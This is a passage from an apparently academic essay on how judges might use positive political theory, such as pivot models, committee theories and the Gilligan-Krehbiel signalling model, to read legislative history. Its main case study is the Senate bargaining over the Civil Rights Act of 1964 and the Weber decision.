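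In all 17 Houses from 1967 to 2000, the party median and the floor median were clearly apart, by 0.44 to 0.79 on a scale where the standard deviation of members' positions is 1. In all 11 Senates from 1967 to 1989, the two pivots were also apart, by 0.13 to 0.98. He used the 60-vote filibuster threshold throughout, although ending debate took 67 votes until 1975, including in 1964, when the Senate debated the Civil Rights Act. The true gridlock interval was therefore wider before 1975, and correcting for this makes the result worse for the pivot model.

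Clinton acknowledges that demanding a perfect fit may be unreasonable, and his figures partly support both models. In the House, between 6% and 26% of the successful votes in each Congress appeared to divide the two medians. In the Senate, the share that appeared to divide the pivots was as high as 28% around 1970, but under 6% in every Congress from 1973 to 1981. He warns that these shares are lower bounds and that the estimates behind them are unstable. A judge could still use either model to decide where to look first for a concession, but not to set an Act's payment rate at 38%.

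### Measuring power without preferences

Poole and Rosenthal use "pivotal" in a different sense, for the southern members who supported John Reagan's bill to regulate the railways. In July 1886 the House preferred his bill to a milder one by 134 votes to 104. Members from the former Confederacy voted for it by 57 to 4, and without them it would have lost by 100 to 77. But they were its most reliable supporters, and the members who could have gone either way were in the North.

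McNollgast would expect the sponsors to have made their concessions to the North. If "pivotal" meant only that a bill needed a group's votes to pass, a judge might give the most weight to the ardent supporters.

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, measures voters' power without considering their preferences. Shapley and Shubik imagine voters joining a coalition one at a time in random order. The pivotal voter is the one who turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and a voter's power is the share of all possible orders in which he or she is pivotal. In a chamber of 100 senators with one vote each, every senator is pivotal in 1% of the orders, whether a bill needs 51 votes or 60.

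Adding the president changes the result. Leaving the House aside, suppose a bill needs either 60 senators and the president, or 67 senators without him. The president is pivotal only when between 60 and 66 senators have joined before him. That is seven of his 101 possible places in the order, so he has about 7% of the power, and each senator has about 0.93%. If the Senate abolished the filibuster, a bill with the president's support would need only 51 votes. He would then be pivotal after any number of senators from 51 to 66, and his share would rise to about 16%.

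The Shapley-Shubik index does not take into account what members want, which makes it useful to someone designing a constitution, who cannot know what future senators will want. It is nearly useless to a judge reading the storm relief Act, because senator 34 and senator 99 have the same score, although senator 34 limited the grants to 38% and senator 99 would have voted for almost any increase. McNollgast identify the swing voter by what members want, as Krehbiel does. When they also count everyone who holds a veto gate, they are closer to Shapley and Shubik, because a committee chair's position gives her the power to block a bill whatever she thinks of it.

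### Who was decisive in 2026?

The Senate's 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills was still in force at the start of December 2026. A senator no longer needs to keep talking on the floor to delay a bill, and can simply object (Mesa, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, 2026). In November 2026, the Senate voted 65 to 31 to end debate on a federal permitting bill (Bureaucracy Times, *The Senate Waives Its Deficit Rule for the Permitting Bill*, 2026).

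Some laws avoid the threshold through budget reconciliation, a procedure Congress created in 1974 for changing taxes and spending. The Senate can pass a reconciliation bill with 51 votes. Both parties have used the procedure for major laws, including the Republican tax cuts of 2017 and the Democrats' Inflation Reduction Act.

In 2026 the Senate dealt with funding for the Department of Homeland Security under both thresholds. After federal immigration officers killed two American citizens in Minnesota, Democratic senators refused to fund the department's immigration enforcement agencies without changes such as body cameras. Republicans had 53 seats, so they needed seven more votes to reach 60. KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) describes how, after a shutdown of several weeks, the Senate unanimously advanced funding for the department without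 those agencies.

Republicans then put the missing money into a reconciliation bill, which could pass without Democratic votes. WXXI News' *Senate Republicans start debate on ICE funding package* (2026) puts the amount at $72 billion. The bill stalled in May because senators were worried about a separate government plan to compensate people who said officials had targeted them for political reasons. It moved forward in June after the acting attorney general told members of Congress that the administration had dropped the plan. A judge looking for the bargain behind this bill would therefore start with the doubts of Republican senators, while Democrats' demands would matter for the earlier vote.

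The threshold can even vary within one bill. The Senate parliamentarian, an official who advises on the rules, found in May that four parts of the immigration package did not qualify for reconciliation. Democrats could force a 60-vote requirement on any of those parts that Republicans kept, according to Townhall's *Senate Parliamentarian Just Delivered Some Brutal News About the Reconciliation Package* (2026). Republicans expected to rewrite the parts instead. A judge could easily mistake such rewritten wording for a concession when the drafters had chosen it to satisfy a budget rule.

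A simple majority of senators can also change how the rules apply by overruling the presiding officer, which creates a new precedent. *Thune vs. Thune* (2026), from amuse on X, a newsletter campaigning for a Republican election bill, points out that the majority leader, John Thune, went against the parliamentarian's advice in May 2025. The Senate was voting to cancel federal waivers that let California set its own limits on car emissions, which Republicans treated as needing only a simple majority. In September 2025 they set another precedent that lets the Senate confirm many lower-ranking nominees in a single vote. Neither change removed the 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills.

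Senator 60 therefore has bargaining power only as long as a majority prefers to keep the threshold. A minority senator who asks for too much may lead the majority to abolish it. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reports that President Trump's pressure on Republicans to end the threshold prompted some senators to put their positions in writing.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell* argues that they will usually need four Republicans, and that the fourth will be very hard to find because whoever casts the 60th vote can expect a well-funded opponent in the next primary. In Krehbiel's model, the fourth Republican is decisive only on bills that Trump is willing to sign. If he vetoes a bill, its supporters need 67 votes in the Senate, and the eleventh Republican becomes decisive.

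This affects the Democrats' argument over whether to abolish the filibuster. Chuck Schumer, who kept his post as Democratic leader on December 1, has promised his colleagues a discussion but has not taken a position. Some Democrats think abolition would be pointless while Trump can veto whatever they pass. The New Republic's *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster* rejects that argument. The pivot model supports the sceptics on bills the president opposes, but on bills he would sign, abolition would move the decisive vote from a Republican to a Democrat. Reconciliation would have the same limits, because the president can veto those bills too.

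Shutt and Figueroa report in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader* that Trump has said he expects to veto a number of bills and then name his terms for signing others. A judge interpreting a law from that Congress would do well to find out what Trump asked for.

### A parliament with one veto player

Most of these difficulties disappear when one group can pass whatever it likes. Land (2015), in *That's Not What I Bargained For*, compares Congress with the British Parliament, where government lawyers draft nearly all the bills that become law. Party managers can expel members who rebel on important votes, so the House of Commons generally accepts only the amendments that ministers support. Land describes Parliament's bargain as accepting or rejecting what the government proposes.

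McNollgast's method for finding the pivotal members would add very little if a British government with a secure majority passed the storm relief bill, because there would be no holdout to identify. A judge who wanted to know what "small" meant could ask what the government meant by it, and British courts have been able to consult the record of parliamentary debates for this purpose since *Pepper v. Hart* in 1992. The judge would still have to decide whether the minister's explanation was honest and whether it should count.

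Congress is different because its leaders often cannot deliver their own members' votes. In September 2008, the House voted 228 to 205 against a plan to rescue the banks, although the president, congressional leaders and the Federal Reserve all supported it. Congress passed a different version on October 3. A judge interpreting the rescue law could compare the two versions and ask what the members who changed their votes had received.

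Even in Britain, a government sometimes has to bargain to pass a bill. Party discipline is weaker in the House of Lords, and when time is short its members can win concessions by prolonging a debate. A coalition government also contains at least two parties that can stop a bill, so a judge can look for a bargain between them. But ministers usually strike that bargain in private before the bill reaches Parliament, and the debates that a judge is allowed to read may not mention it.

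## Does a committee speak for the whole chamber?

Committees write many of the explanations that judges find in a bill's record. McNollgast tell judges to give a committee's majority report heavy weight, because its writers act for the chamber and can lose influence if they mislead it. That is a reason to think the writers are honest, but they may still want something that most of their colleagues do not.

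Suppose the House Agriculture Committee's report on the storm relief bill explains that "small" covers farms of up to 800 acres. If the committee's members want much the same things as the rest of the House, that figure is good evidence of what the House agreed to. If most of the committee's members come from districts with large farms, it may only be the figure they hoped a judge would adopt. Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about which description fits committees better.

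### Trading influence

According to the distributive theory, legislators join the committees that can do the most for their districts, and each committee largely controls policy in its own area. In *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, Weingast and Marshall (1988) ask why legislators would organise themselves this way rather than just trade votes.

Suppose one group of members wants dams and another wants an agency to regulate freight rates. They could agree to vote for each other's bills. But once the dams were built, the first group would have nothing more to gain from the deal and could join other members in abolishing the agency. The second group foresees this and refuses to trade.

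Weingast and Marshall argue that committees solve this problem because only the committee in charge of a subject can bring a bill on it to the floor. If the second group controls the committee that oversees the agency, it can ignore any bill to abolish the agency. Members can keep their committee seats as long as they win re-election, so the protection lasts. In effect, a member from a farming district gives up influence over housing in return for influence over farming.

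New members therefore have good reason to ask for the committees that matter most at home. In six Congresses between 1961 and 1975, 59% of new members got their first choice. The share was 94% where there were fewer requests than vacancies, and about 30% where there were more than two requests per vacancy. Members who got nothing they had asked for usually went to a committee nobody wanted, such as Post Office. That risk discouraged members from asking for the most powerful committees.

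Districts with a member on a relevant committee also did better. In 1970 the government approved 31% of applications for water and sewage grants from districts represented on the relevant appropriations subcommittee, compared with 18% from districts with no member on either of the two committees concerned.

A committee can refuse to report a bill, but once it does, other members can usually amend it. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, therefore trace the committee's power to a later stage, the conference where the two chambers settle their differences. Committee members negotiate for their chamber there, and can let a bill die if the floor has changed it too much. This would explain why members sometimes vote down amendments that a clear majority supports. (Congress holds far fewer formal conferences today, so the argument applies better to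 older laws.)

For example, most members of the House might want to deny storm relief to farmers who earn more than $200,000 a year, while the Agriculture Committee would rather have no bill than accept that limit. Members who favour the limit may vote against it to save the bill. A judge who followed McNollgast's rule on defeated amendments would conclude that the House agreed to pay rich farmers. The judge would be right, but the vote does not show that most members wanted to pay them, or that they would have been as generous on a question nobody raised.

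Weingast was also one of the three McNollgast authors, and his two positions are hard to reconcile. If committee members have unusual preferences, their reports seem a poor guide to what the chamber wanted. He could reply that the chamber knowingly gave the committee control of farm policy, so the committee's preferences are part of the bargain. But members gave up only some of their say over which bills come to a vote. A bill still needs a majority, and a committee that puts 800 acres in its report instead of the bill avoids having to win a majority for that figure.

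### Paying for information

The House often agrees to a closed rule for a committee's bill, which would be odd if committees were full of members with preferences unlike the rest of the chamber's. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that the majority agrees to closed rules to get information from committees. Krehbiel developed this informational theory further in a 1991 book.

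In their model, the outcome of a policy equals the policy plus an unknown shock, or x = p + ω. The shock is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The committee can learn the exact value, but doing so lowers its payoff. The floor, which stands for a majority of the chamber, knows whether the committee has learned the value, but not what the value is. Each side wants the outcome to be as close as possible to its ideal point, and its loss is the square of the distance.

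Suppose a storm has cost farmers $1 billion. Private insurance will repay anywhere from nothing to the full amount, and only the committee can find out how much. The insurance money is the shock, the government's grants are the policy, and the total that farmers receive is the outcome. The floor wants farmers to receive $1 billion and the committee wants them to receive $1.1 billion, so the two ideal points are 0.1 apart.

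If the committee does no research, the floor expects insurance to pay $500 million, so it adds $500 million in grants. The total is right on average, but it could be anything from $500 million to $1.5 billion. The floor's average loss is the variance of the shock, 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the committee knows how much insurance will pay, and the floor considers the bill under an open rule, which lets it make any amendment it likes. If the floor believed any figure it heard, the committee would always understate the true one by $100 million. If insurance were going to pay $500 million, for example, the committee would claim $400 million. The floor would then vote for grants of $600 million, and farmers would receive the $1.1 billion that the committee wants. The floor can foresee this, so it cannot trust an exact figure from the committee.

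The floor can believe a vaguer claim, such as whether insurance will pay "a little" or "a lot", if the dividing line is in the right place. Suppose the line were at $500 million, and the floor would vote for grants of $750 million on hearing "a little" and $250 million on hearing "a lot". A committee that expected insurance to pay $550 million would say "a little", even though that is above the line, because a total of $1.3 billion in insurance and grants is closer to what it wants than $800 million.

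With the line at $700 million, the committee no longer gains by lying.

| What the committee claims | Floor's best guess about insurance | Grants | Total if insurance pays exactly $700 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance will pay less than $700 million | $350 million | $650 million | $1.35 billion |
| Insurance will pay more than $700 million | $850 million | $150 million | $850 million |

Both totals in the last column are $250 million from the committee's $1.1 billion, so a committee that expects exactly $700 million does equally well with either claim. It does better with the first claim if it expects less, and with the second if it expects more. In either case the claim it prefers is the true one, so the floor can believe it. The floor's average loss falls to (0.7³ + 0.3³) ÷ 12, or 0.031.

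At most two claims can work here, because a scheme with three or more would require the ideal points to be less than $83 million apart. The floor could also ignore the committee altogether.

For every dollar the ideal points move apart, the dividing line rises by two dollars. When they are $250 million apart, the line reaches $1 billion, and the committee would say "a little" whatever it knew. The floor learns nothing, and its loss is 0.083 again.

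Suppose instead that the committee's bill comes to the floor under a closed rule, so members can only accept it or keep the existing law, which already provides grants of $500 million.

| Insurance pays | What happens | Total for farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $200 million | The committee's bill raises the total to its ideal, and passes | $1.1 billion |
| $200 million to $400 million | The committee proposes grants of $900 million, and the bill passes | $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion |
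| $400 million to $600 million | The floor keeps the existing grants | $900 million to $1.1 billion |
| More than $600 million | The committee's bill cuts the total to its ideal, and passes | $1.1 billion |

In the first and last rows, the floor can work out the insurance figure from the bill, and it accepts the bill because existing law would miss the floor's target by more. In the middle rows, existing grants are closer to adequate and the committee would be tempted to exaggerate, so the floor cannot work out the exact figure.

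Farmers receive $1.1 billion on average, $100 million more than the floor's target. But the total varies much less than under the open rule, and the floor's average loss falls to 0.015. The committee will also accept research costs about two-thirds higher, because it expects to get what it wants.

Under Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas, the floor prefers a closed rule until the ideal points are almost $160 million apart. Beyond that distance, it accepts a closed rule only if the committee would not do the research without one. When the ideal points are very far apart, the floor prefers an open rule whatever the research costs.

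Their example is energy policy in the 1970s, when several sessions of Congress ended without an energy law. The House then set up a special committee with its own staff, which made research easier. Its members were more moderate than those of many committees that had shared responsibility for energy, and the House allowed no amendments except the committee's own. Energy legislation then passed.

Gilligan and Krehbiel admit that in their model the floor chooses the rule before the committee reports, whereas the House votes on the rule afterwards. They argue that party leaders and the Rules Committee have reputations to protect, so a committee can usually count on the treatment it was promised. Their model also has no penalty for lying. Penalties like those McNollgast describe would let the floor believe more detailed claims.

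In 1989 the two scholars extended the model to committees whose members disagree with each other. A member who wants cheaper storm relief has a strong reason to expose a low estimate of the insurance money, so the floor can learn more from a divided committee than from a united one.

### How unusual are committees?

The distributive theory predicts that many committees will be "preference outliers", whose members want something noticeably different from the rest of the chamber. The informational theory predicts that outliers will be rare, because the chamber learns little from them.

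Weingast and Marshall tested this with ratings from 0 to 100 that interest groups gave members of the House in 1978. A t-statistic divides the difference between two averages by the difference that chance alone would typically produce, and researchers usually take values above about 2 seriously. The last column of the table shows the statistic recalculated assuming the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points.

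| Committee or subcommittee (rating) | Members | Their average | Rest of the House | Published t-statistic | With a standard deviation of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Services (support for defence) | 38 | 76.8 | 59.1 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| International Relations (support for defence) | 37 | 50.2 | 61.7 | 11.4 | 2.3 |
| Consumer Protection (liberal voting) | 8 | 55.5 | 37.9 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Economic Opportunity (support for unions) | 4 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 3.3 | 0.6 |

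The published figures imply a standard deviation of only 5 or 6 points, which would put nearly every member within about 12 points of the average. Ratings that separate an interest group's friends from its enemies are much more spread out. According to *The Committee Outlier Debate*, a later review, the strong result comes mostly from errors in carrying out the tests. The Armed Services Committee still looks unusual after these errors are corrected, but the two subcommittees are too small to show much.

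In 1990 Krehbiel ran similar tests on four Congresses between 1979 and 1987. With few exceptions, he could not reject the hypothesis that a committee had the same preferences as the chamber. But such a test can easily miss a real difference. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points and a committee has 40 members, its average must differ from the chamber's by more than 9 points for the test to detect a difference.

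Hall and Grofman (1990), in *The Committee Assignment Process and the Conditional Nature of Committee Bias*, object that floor votes are the wrong data for measuring committee bias. A member from a wheat district and a member from a large city might vote the same way on most issues and earn the same rating, although only one of them cares how much the government pays farmers. Hall and Grofman also argue that committees are outliers only under some conditions. One would expect bias on a subject like farm grants, which matter a great deal in some districts and hardly at all in others.

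Later researchers tried to improve the statistics. John Londregan and James Snyder allowed for errors in measuring members' preferences, and found outlying committees more often than Krehbiel had. Tim Groseclose had a computer draw thousands of random committees from the Congress of 1985–87 to test whether ten real ones were more unusual than chance would produce. Espino and Franz (2003) repeated and extended his tests.

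*Outlying committees in the statehouse* (2000) examines the lower houses of 12 states. Besides votes, the researchers used surveys and the characteristics of members' districts, which partly answers Hall and Grofman's complaint about the data. They found outlying committees were rare, especially among those that control the chamber's business.

The evidence does not justify assuming that committees are generally biased, but some probably are. A judge would have to check the particular committee, looking at its members' districts as well as their votes.

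### The majority party's committees

Weingast and Marshall assumed that parties place no constraints on individual members. Scholars who believe parties run Congress disagree, because a member who defies the party has something to lose. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* gives the example of the House Democratic Caucus, whose rules required members to support its decisions on how to organise the chamber. Anyone who refused risked losing caucus membership, which is valuable when the party has a majority.

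On this partisan view, committees work mainly for the majority party. Cox and McCubbins argue that the party can let members with unusual views dominate a committee that affects few other districts. The party has to be more careful with tax and spending committees, because their decisions affect every member's chances of re-election.

Brookings (2017) publishes ideology scores for House committees, in which positive numbers are conservative. The Appropriations Committee's average rose from 0.025 in 1951 to 0.164 in 1953, when the Republicans controlled the House, and fell to 0.012 in 1955, after the Democrats regained it. Each party's own average on the committee changed much less, so the committee moved mainly because the parties' shares of its seats changed. The House's membership had shifted in the same direction, so this does not make the committee unrepresentative.

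Members' committee choices also seem to reflect party. According to *The Partisanship of House Committees and Member Self-Selection*, the great majority of committee seats cover subjects with no special benefits for members' districts, yet members value some of these seats highly, including those on Foreign Affairs and Rules. The distributive theory does not explain this well. LegBranch's *Which House committees are the most partisan?* suggests that some members pick a committee where they can fight the other party, while others pick one where they can work with it.

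### Reading a report

A judge who accepts the distributive theory should work out which way the committee leans. If its members come from districts with large farms, a report saying that "small" includes 800 acres is weak evidence for that reading. The report would be much better evidence if it said that "small" excludes 800 acres, because the members would have had no reason to concede this unless they had to.

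On the informational theory, a judge can rely more on a report's broad claims than on its exact figures. If the Agriculture Committee reported that insurance would cover little of the damage, the judge can assume that members believed this and expected the grants to pay for most of the damage. The judge has less reason to trust an exact figure, unless the committee wanted much the same as the chamber or the committee's generous and thrifty members agreed on the figure.

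On the partisan view, a House report shows what the majority party wanted. That may be enough if the party passed the bill with only its own votes. If the bill also needed votes from the other party in the Senate, the report may omit what those senators demanded.

The rule under which the House debated the bill also matters. Suppose the Act promises farmers "adequate" grants, and insurance then pays less than anyone expected. If members could amend the bill, they would have aimed for a total of $1 billion, so a judge should read "adequate" as enough to cover the loss, even if the committee hoped for more.

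Under a closed rule, members knowingly accepted a bill that would give farmers about $1.1 billion, because they preferred it to the existing law. A judge who follows McNollgast could then read "adequate" more generously, since the committee's aim was part of the deal.

However, a closed rule gives a judge less reason to trust the details of the report. Members cannot amend a report, but under an open rule a member who disliked its figure of 800 acres could have moved to write 200 into the bill. If nobody did, that is some evidence that those who read the report found 800 acceptable. Under a closed rule nobody could offer that amendment, and a member who objected to the definition might still have voted for the bill to get the grants.

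## What did the pivotal senators of 1964 agree to?

A judge reading the Civil Rights Act of 1964 has no Senate committee report to weigh, because the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, kept the bill out of committee. James Eastland of Mississippi, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, would have blocked it. While senators debated the bill on the floor for months, its managers negotiated changes with the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, because they needed Republican votes to end a filibuster.

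Rodriguez and Weingast (2003), in *The Positive Political Theory of Legislative History*, use this episode to apply the McNollgast approach to a single statute. They argue that judges have relied too much on the Act's champions, who had reason to make it sound broader than the bill that could pass. They call their focus on the pivotal senators partly an "accounting device" for finding the changes that won those votes, and they do not claim that a senator deserves extra say for being the last to join a coalition. Most of the cases they discuss concern Title VII, which bans discrimination by employers and unions.

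### Counting to 67

The House passed the bill by 290 votes to 130 in February 1964, after adding sex to the forbidden grounds for discrimination in Title VII. Howard Smith of Virginia, who opposed the bill, had proposed the addition, and Gittinger and Fisher (2004), in *LBJ Champions the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, think he hoped it would sink the bill. If so, a wrecking amendment of the kind that worried Jorgensen and Shepsle became law.

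Southern Democrats in the Senate were certain to filibuster. They had let the civil rights bills of 1957 and 1960 come to a vote only after supporters had removed most of the provisions that would have made them effective. Ending debate took two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 took part. Rodriguez and Weingast count 67 Democrats, of whom 20 were southern opponents. That left 47 possible Democratic votes, so the sponsors needed at least 20 of the 33 Republicans.

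On June 10 the Senate ended the filibuster by 71 votes to 29. According to the Dirksen Congressional Center's *On Civil Rights* (2004), 44 Democrats and 27 Republicans voted to end it. Three Democrats from outside the South joined the 20 southerners in voting against, so the sponsors turned out to need 23 Republicans and had four votes to spare.

If the 33 Republicans are ranked from most to least willing, the median is the 17th. The sponsors needed the 20th, and in the end the 23rd, so they had to satisfy someone more reluctant than the median Republican. Rodriguez and Weingast say that there were fewer than 20 moderate or liberal Republicans, and that the median Republican was nearly as conservative as the median southern Democrat. They conclude that conservative Republicans were the pivots.

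Their evidence includes ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, which combine votes on many subjects. The two groups were far apart on civil rights, since 27 of the 33 Republicans voted to end the filibuster and only one of the 21 southern Democrats did. A senator could earn a conservative rating by opposing federal control of business without wanting to protect segregation. A judge needs evidence about the bill itself to work out what the pivotal senators wanted from Title VII.

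Some of that evidence comes from the last days before the vote on ending debate. Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa and several other Republicans asked for votes on three amendments, and the leaders postponed that vote by a day for them. The Senate adopted one amendment, on jury trials, and rejected the other two, including one to limit Title VII to firms with at least 100 workers. The request took effort from senators whose votes were still in doubt, and it suggests that some of them worried about how many businesses the law would reach.

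### Did Dirksen's amendments matter?

Rodriguez and Weingast contrast two accounts of how the sponsors won these senators over, which they call the "Innocuous Dirksen" and "Indispensable Dirksen" theses. In the first, Dirksen's amendments changed little of importance but gave him a share of the credit and his colleagues a reason to vote yes. In the second, the bill became law only because of the terms he negotiated.

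People on both sides had reason to misdescribe those terms. Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic floor manager, told the Senate that some of the most disputed changes only stated what the bill already meant. Ardent supporters have reason to play down concessions, as the sponsor of the storm relief bill did in insisting that "small" hardly limited anything. Dirksen had to show Republicans that he had won something. Roy Wilkins, who led the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, had feared that Dirksen would gut the bill. Two days after the vote, he wrote to Dirksen to admit his mistake, according to the Dirksen Congressional Center. His letter suggests that civil rights groups felt they had lost little, though he was also thanking a man whose help he might need again.

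Comparing the texts is more reliable. The table lists the main changes that the Mansfield-Dirksen substitute, the version that ended the filibuster, made to Title VII of the House bill.

| Subject | House bill | Senate substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | A new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could sue employers | Workers had to sue for themselves, although the attorney general could sue over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination |
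| States with their own laws | The EEOC could agree to leave cases to an effective state agency | A worker had to give the state agency time to act first |
| Remedies, section 706(g) | A court could act against an employer that had broken Title VII | A court could act only if the employer had done so "intentionally" |
| Racial balance, section 703(j) | Nothing | Title VII does not require preferential treatment to correct a racial imbalance |
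| Seniority and merit, section 703(h) | Nothing | Employers may treat workers differently under a genuine seniority or merit system, if they do not intend to discriminate |

The thesis that the substitute was innocuous is hard to defend on enforcement, because it took away the Commission's power to sue, which Congress did not restore until 1972. In his speech before the vote, Dirksen said he had wanted a workable bill with "due regard for the progress made" by state and local governments, which fits the change in favour of state agencies.

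The thesis is more plausible for the changes to what employers may do. Humphrey said that the word "intentionally" clarified the title without altering it, because nobody could discriminate "because of" race by accident. He also described section 703(j) as a clarification. If he was right, the pivotal senators bargained mostly over who would enforce the law and accepted the sponsors' account of what it banned.

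Humphrey, Dirksen, their staffs and Justice Department officials met throughout the winter and spring to negotiate, and the Dirksen Congressional Center publishes notes that an aide, Stephen Horn, took at those meetings. Few statutes have a private record like this. But senators who stayed out of the meetings did not know what was said there, so a remark in the notes is weak evidence of what the other pivotal Republicans accepted.

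### The training programme at Kaiser

Until 1974, the Kaiser aluminium company's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, filled its skilled craft jobs with people who already had craft experience. Few black workers had any, because craft unions had long excluded them. Fewer than 2% of the plant's craft workers were black, compared with 39% of the area's workforce.

That year the company and the United Steelworkers agreed to train production workers for craft jobs. They would choose trainees by seniority but reserve half the places for black workers until the black share of the craft workforce matched that of the local workforce. Brian Weber, a white production worker, did not get a place, although he had more seniority than some of the black workers who did. He sued under Title VII. Section 703(a) bans discrimination against "any individual" because of race, and section 703(d) applies the ban to training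 programmes.

In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) the Supreme Court ruled against Weber by five votes to two, with two justices taking no part. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, admitted that Weber's reading of the words had some force. But he thought that Congress had mainly wanted to open jobs to black workers, and that it would be perverse to use the Act against a voluntary plan with the same aim. He noted that under section 703(j) nothing in Title VII shall "require" preferential treatment, and argued that Congress could easily have written "require or permit" if it had meant to ban voluntary preferences too.

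Justice William Rehnquist replied with a long history of the debates, in which the bill's supporters repeatedly promised that it would ban quotas. His best evidence was the memorandum in which Senators Clark and Case had written that an employer would not be "obliged, or indeed permitted" to prefer black applicants for future vacancies. Chief Justice Warren Burger joined him and added that as a member of Congress he would have been inclined to vote for plans like Kaiser's, but that the Act forbade them.

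### What the swing Republicans had been promised

Rodriguez and Weingast count Weber among the rulings that gave ardent supporters more than they had won in Congress. On the pivot reading, a judge asks what the reluctant Republicans thought they were voting for. The bill's opponents had tried for months to frighten them with warnings of racial quotas. The sponsors answered with assurances, and then with section 703(j). A senator who needed that much reassurance probably did not think he was voting to let an employer reserve half its training places by race.

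The assurances pass McNollgast's tests for believable statements. Clark and Case managed Title VII in the debate, and they spoke to colleagues who could still withhold their votes. They also described a narrower law than ardent supporters usually claim to have written. Thomas Kuchel of California, Humphrey's Republican co-manager according to the U.S. Senate's *Proponents Build a Strategy for Success*, told the Senate that the bill was colour-blind.

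Rodriguez distrusts the Clark-Case memorandum because it predates the substitute. But when Humphrey presented section 703(j), he said that it stated what the sponsors had maintained all along and did not change the substance of the title. A senator listening to him had reason to think that the memorandum's answer on preferences still held.

Oddly, if section 703(j) was innocuous, as one Dirksen thesis holds, the House's ban on discrimination against any individual survived unchanged, and Weber should have won. If it was indispensable, as the other holds, a judge has to decide what the Republicans got in return for their votes, and Brennan had a plausible answer.

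### Nourse's reading of section 703(j)

Nourse ranks evidence by how close it is to the final decision on the words, and she thinks Rehnquist made the bill's history much too difficult. She tends to disagree with the result in Weber, but she considers Brennan's opinion less of a failure than many scholars do, because he at least found the most important provision, section 703(j). That section was Congress's last and most specific decision about quotas, and it was part of the package that won 67 votes. She therefore argues that a judge should begin with it and that it should prevail over the general bans in sections 703(a) and 703(d).

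Much of Rehnquist's history then falls away, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Date | Weight on the pivot reading | Weight on Nourse's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about quotas by House opponents | November 1963 | None, because they were outside the coalition | None, for the same reason |
| Clark-Case memorandum | April 1964 | Heavy, if the substitute left its subject unchanged | Little, because section 703(j) came later |
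| Section 703(j) | May to June 1964 | Heavy, as the concession on quotas | The most |
| Edmund Muskie's speech on section 703(j) | After the vote to end debate | None, as one supporter's speech | Some, because it concerned the final words |

House members could not have debated section 703(j), because it was not yet in the bill. Nourse also dismisses the Senate's debate about sending the bill to committee, since that motion failed. Her claim that the motion's supporters opposed the bill is not quite right. According to the U.S. Senate, Wayne Morse of Oregon, who made the motion, supported the bill and objected only to the leaders' strategy.

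Muskie's speech supports Rehnquist's side of the argument, and Nourse considers speeches like it, made after the vote to end debate, the most persuasive part of the dissent. She thinks the dissent would have been stronger if Rehnquist had cut it to a few pages about section 703(j).

Nourse's argument that section 703(j) prevails over the earlier sections is less convincing. Suppose one section of the storm relief Act forbids payments to farms of more than 200 acres, and a later section provides that nothing in the Act requires the Department of Agriculture to pay farms of more than 100 acres. The Department may then refuse a farmer with 150 acres, but it still may not pay one with 300. In the same way, a rule that Title VII does not require preferences leaves open whether another section forbids them, which was the question in Weber's case. Nourse's method finds the text that senators fought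 over, but that text did not answer this question.

### The case for Brennan

Brennan also made an argument about pivotal legislators. He wrote that Title VII could not have passed without members who traditionally resisted federal regulation of business. In return for their support, they had demanded that the law interfere as little as possible with the freedom of managers and unions. He quoted a statement by House Republicans who supported the bill, including William McCulloch, the party's leading House negotiator on civil rights. On Brennan's account, Dirksen's colleagues feared federal officials who would count workers by race and order companies to hire more of one group. A plan that a company and a union chose themselves did not raise that fear, and a court that struck it down would be interfering with management in just the way those members had opposed.

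This account is good on the Republicans' bargaining, which concentrated on the Commission's powers and the number of firms covered, but weaker on what they thought Title VII banned. A member of Congress can want a law to leave employers alone in general and still expect its central prohibition to protect white workers. Kaiser's plan was also less voluntary than Brennan implied, because the company had government contracts and federal officials were pressing contractors to employ more black craft workers.

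Brennan's argument from the missing words "or permit" has a similar weakness. Senators who had read in the Clark-Case memorandum that the bill already forbade preferences had no reason to forbid them again. But Nourse points out that some supporters used "discriminate" for any difference in treatment, and others only for treating minorities worse out of prejudice. General promises that the bill banned discrimination against everyone therefore prove less than Rehnquist thought. The memorandum is stronger evidence because it dealt with preferences directly.

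Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with Brennan, gave a practical reason for the result. An employer with almost no black craft workers risked a suit by black workers over past discrimination, and another by white workers if it tried to remedy it. If the law punished any attempt at a remedy, employers would do nothing until a court ordered them to act. Nobody in 1964 seems to have bargained over that dilemma, which a case the Court decided in 1971 helped make so acute.

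On balance the evidence of what the pivotal senators had accepted favours Weber, mainly because the bill's own managers had answered the question in writing while votes were still in doubt. That does not settle whether the Court should have ruled for him. (Whether judges should respect terms that the sponsors had to accept because of a segregationist filibuster is a separate question.)

### Tests at Duke Power

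Before Title VII took effect in July 1965, Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina employed black workers only in its lowest-paid department. On the day the law took effect, the company added two general aptitude tests to its requirements for new employees in the better departments, which also included a high school diploma. Black applicants failed to meet these requirements more often, and there was no evidence that the tests or the diploma predicted job performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an employer violates Title VII if it uses a requirement that excludes black applicants more often and does not show that the requirement relates to the job, even if it did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination "disparate impact".

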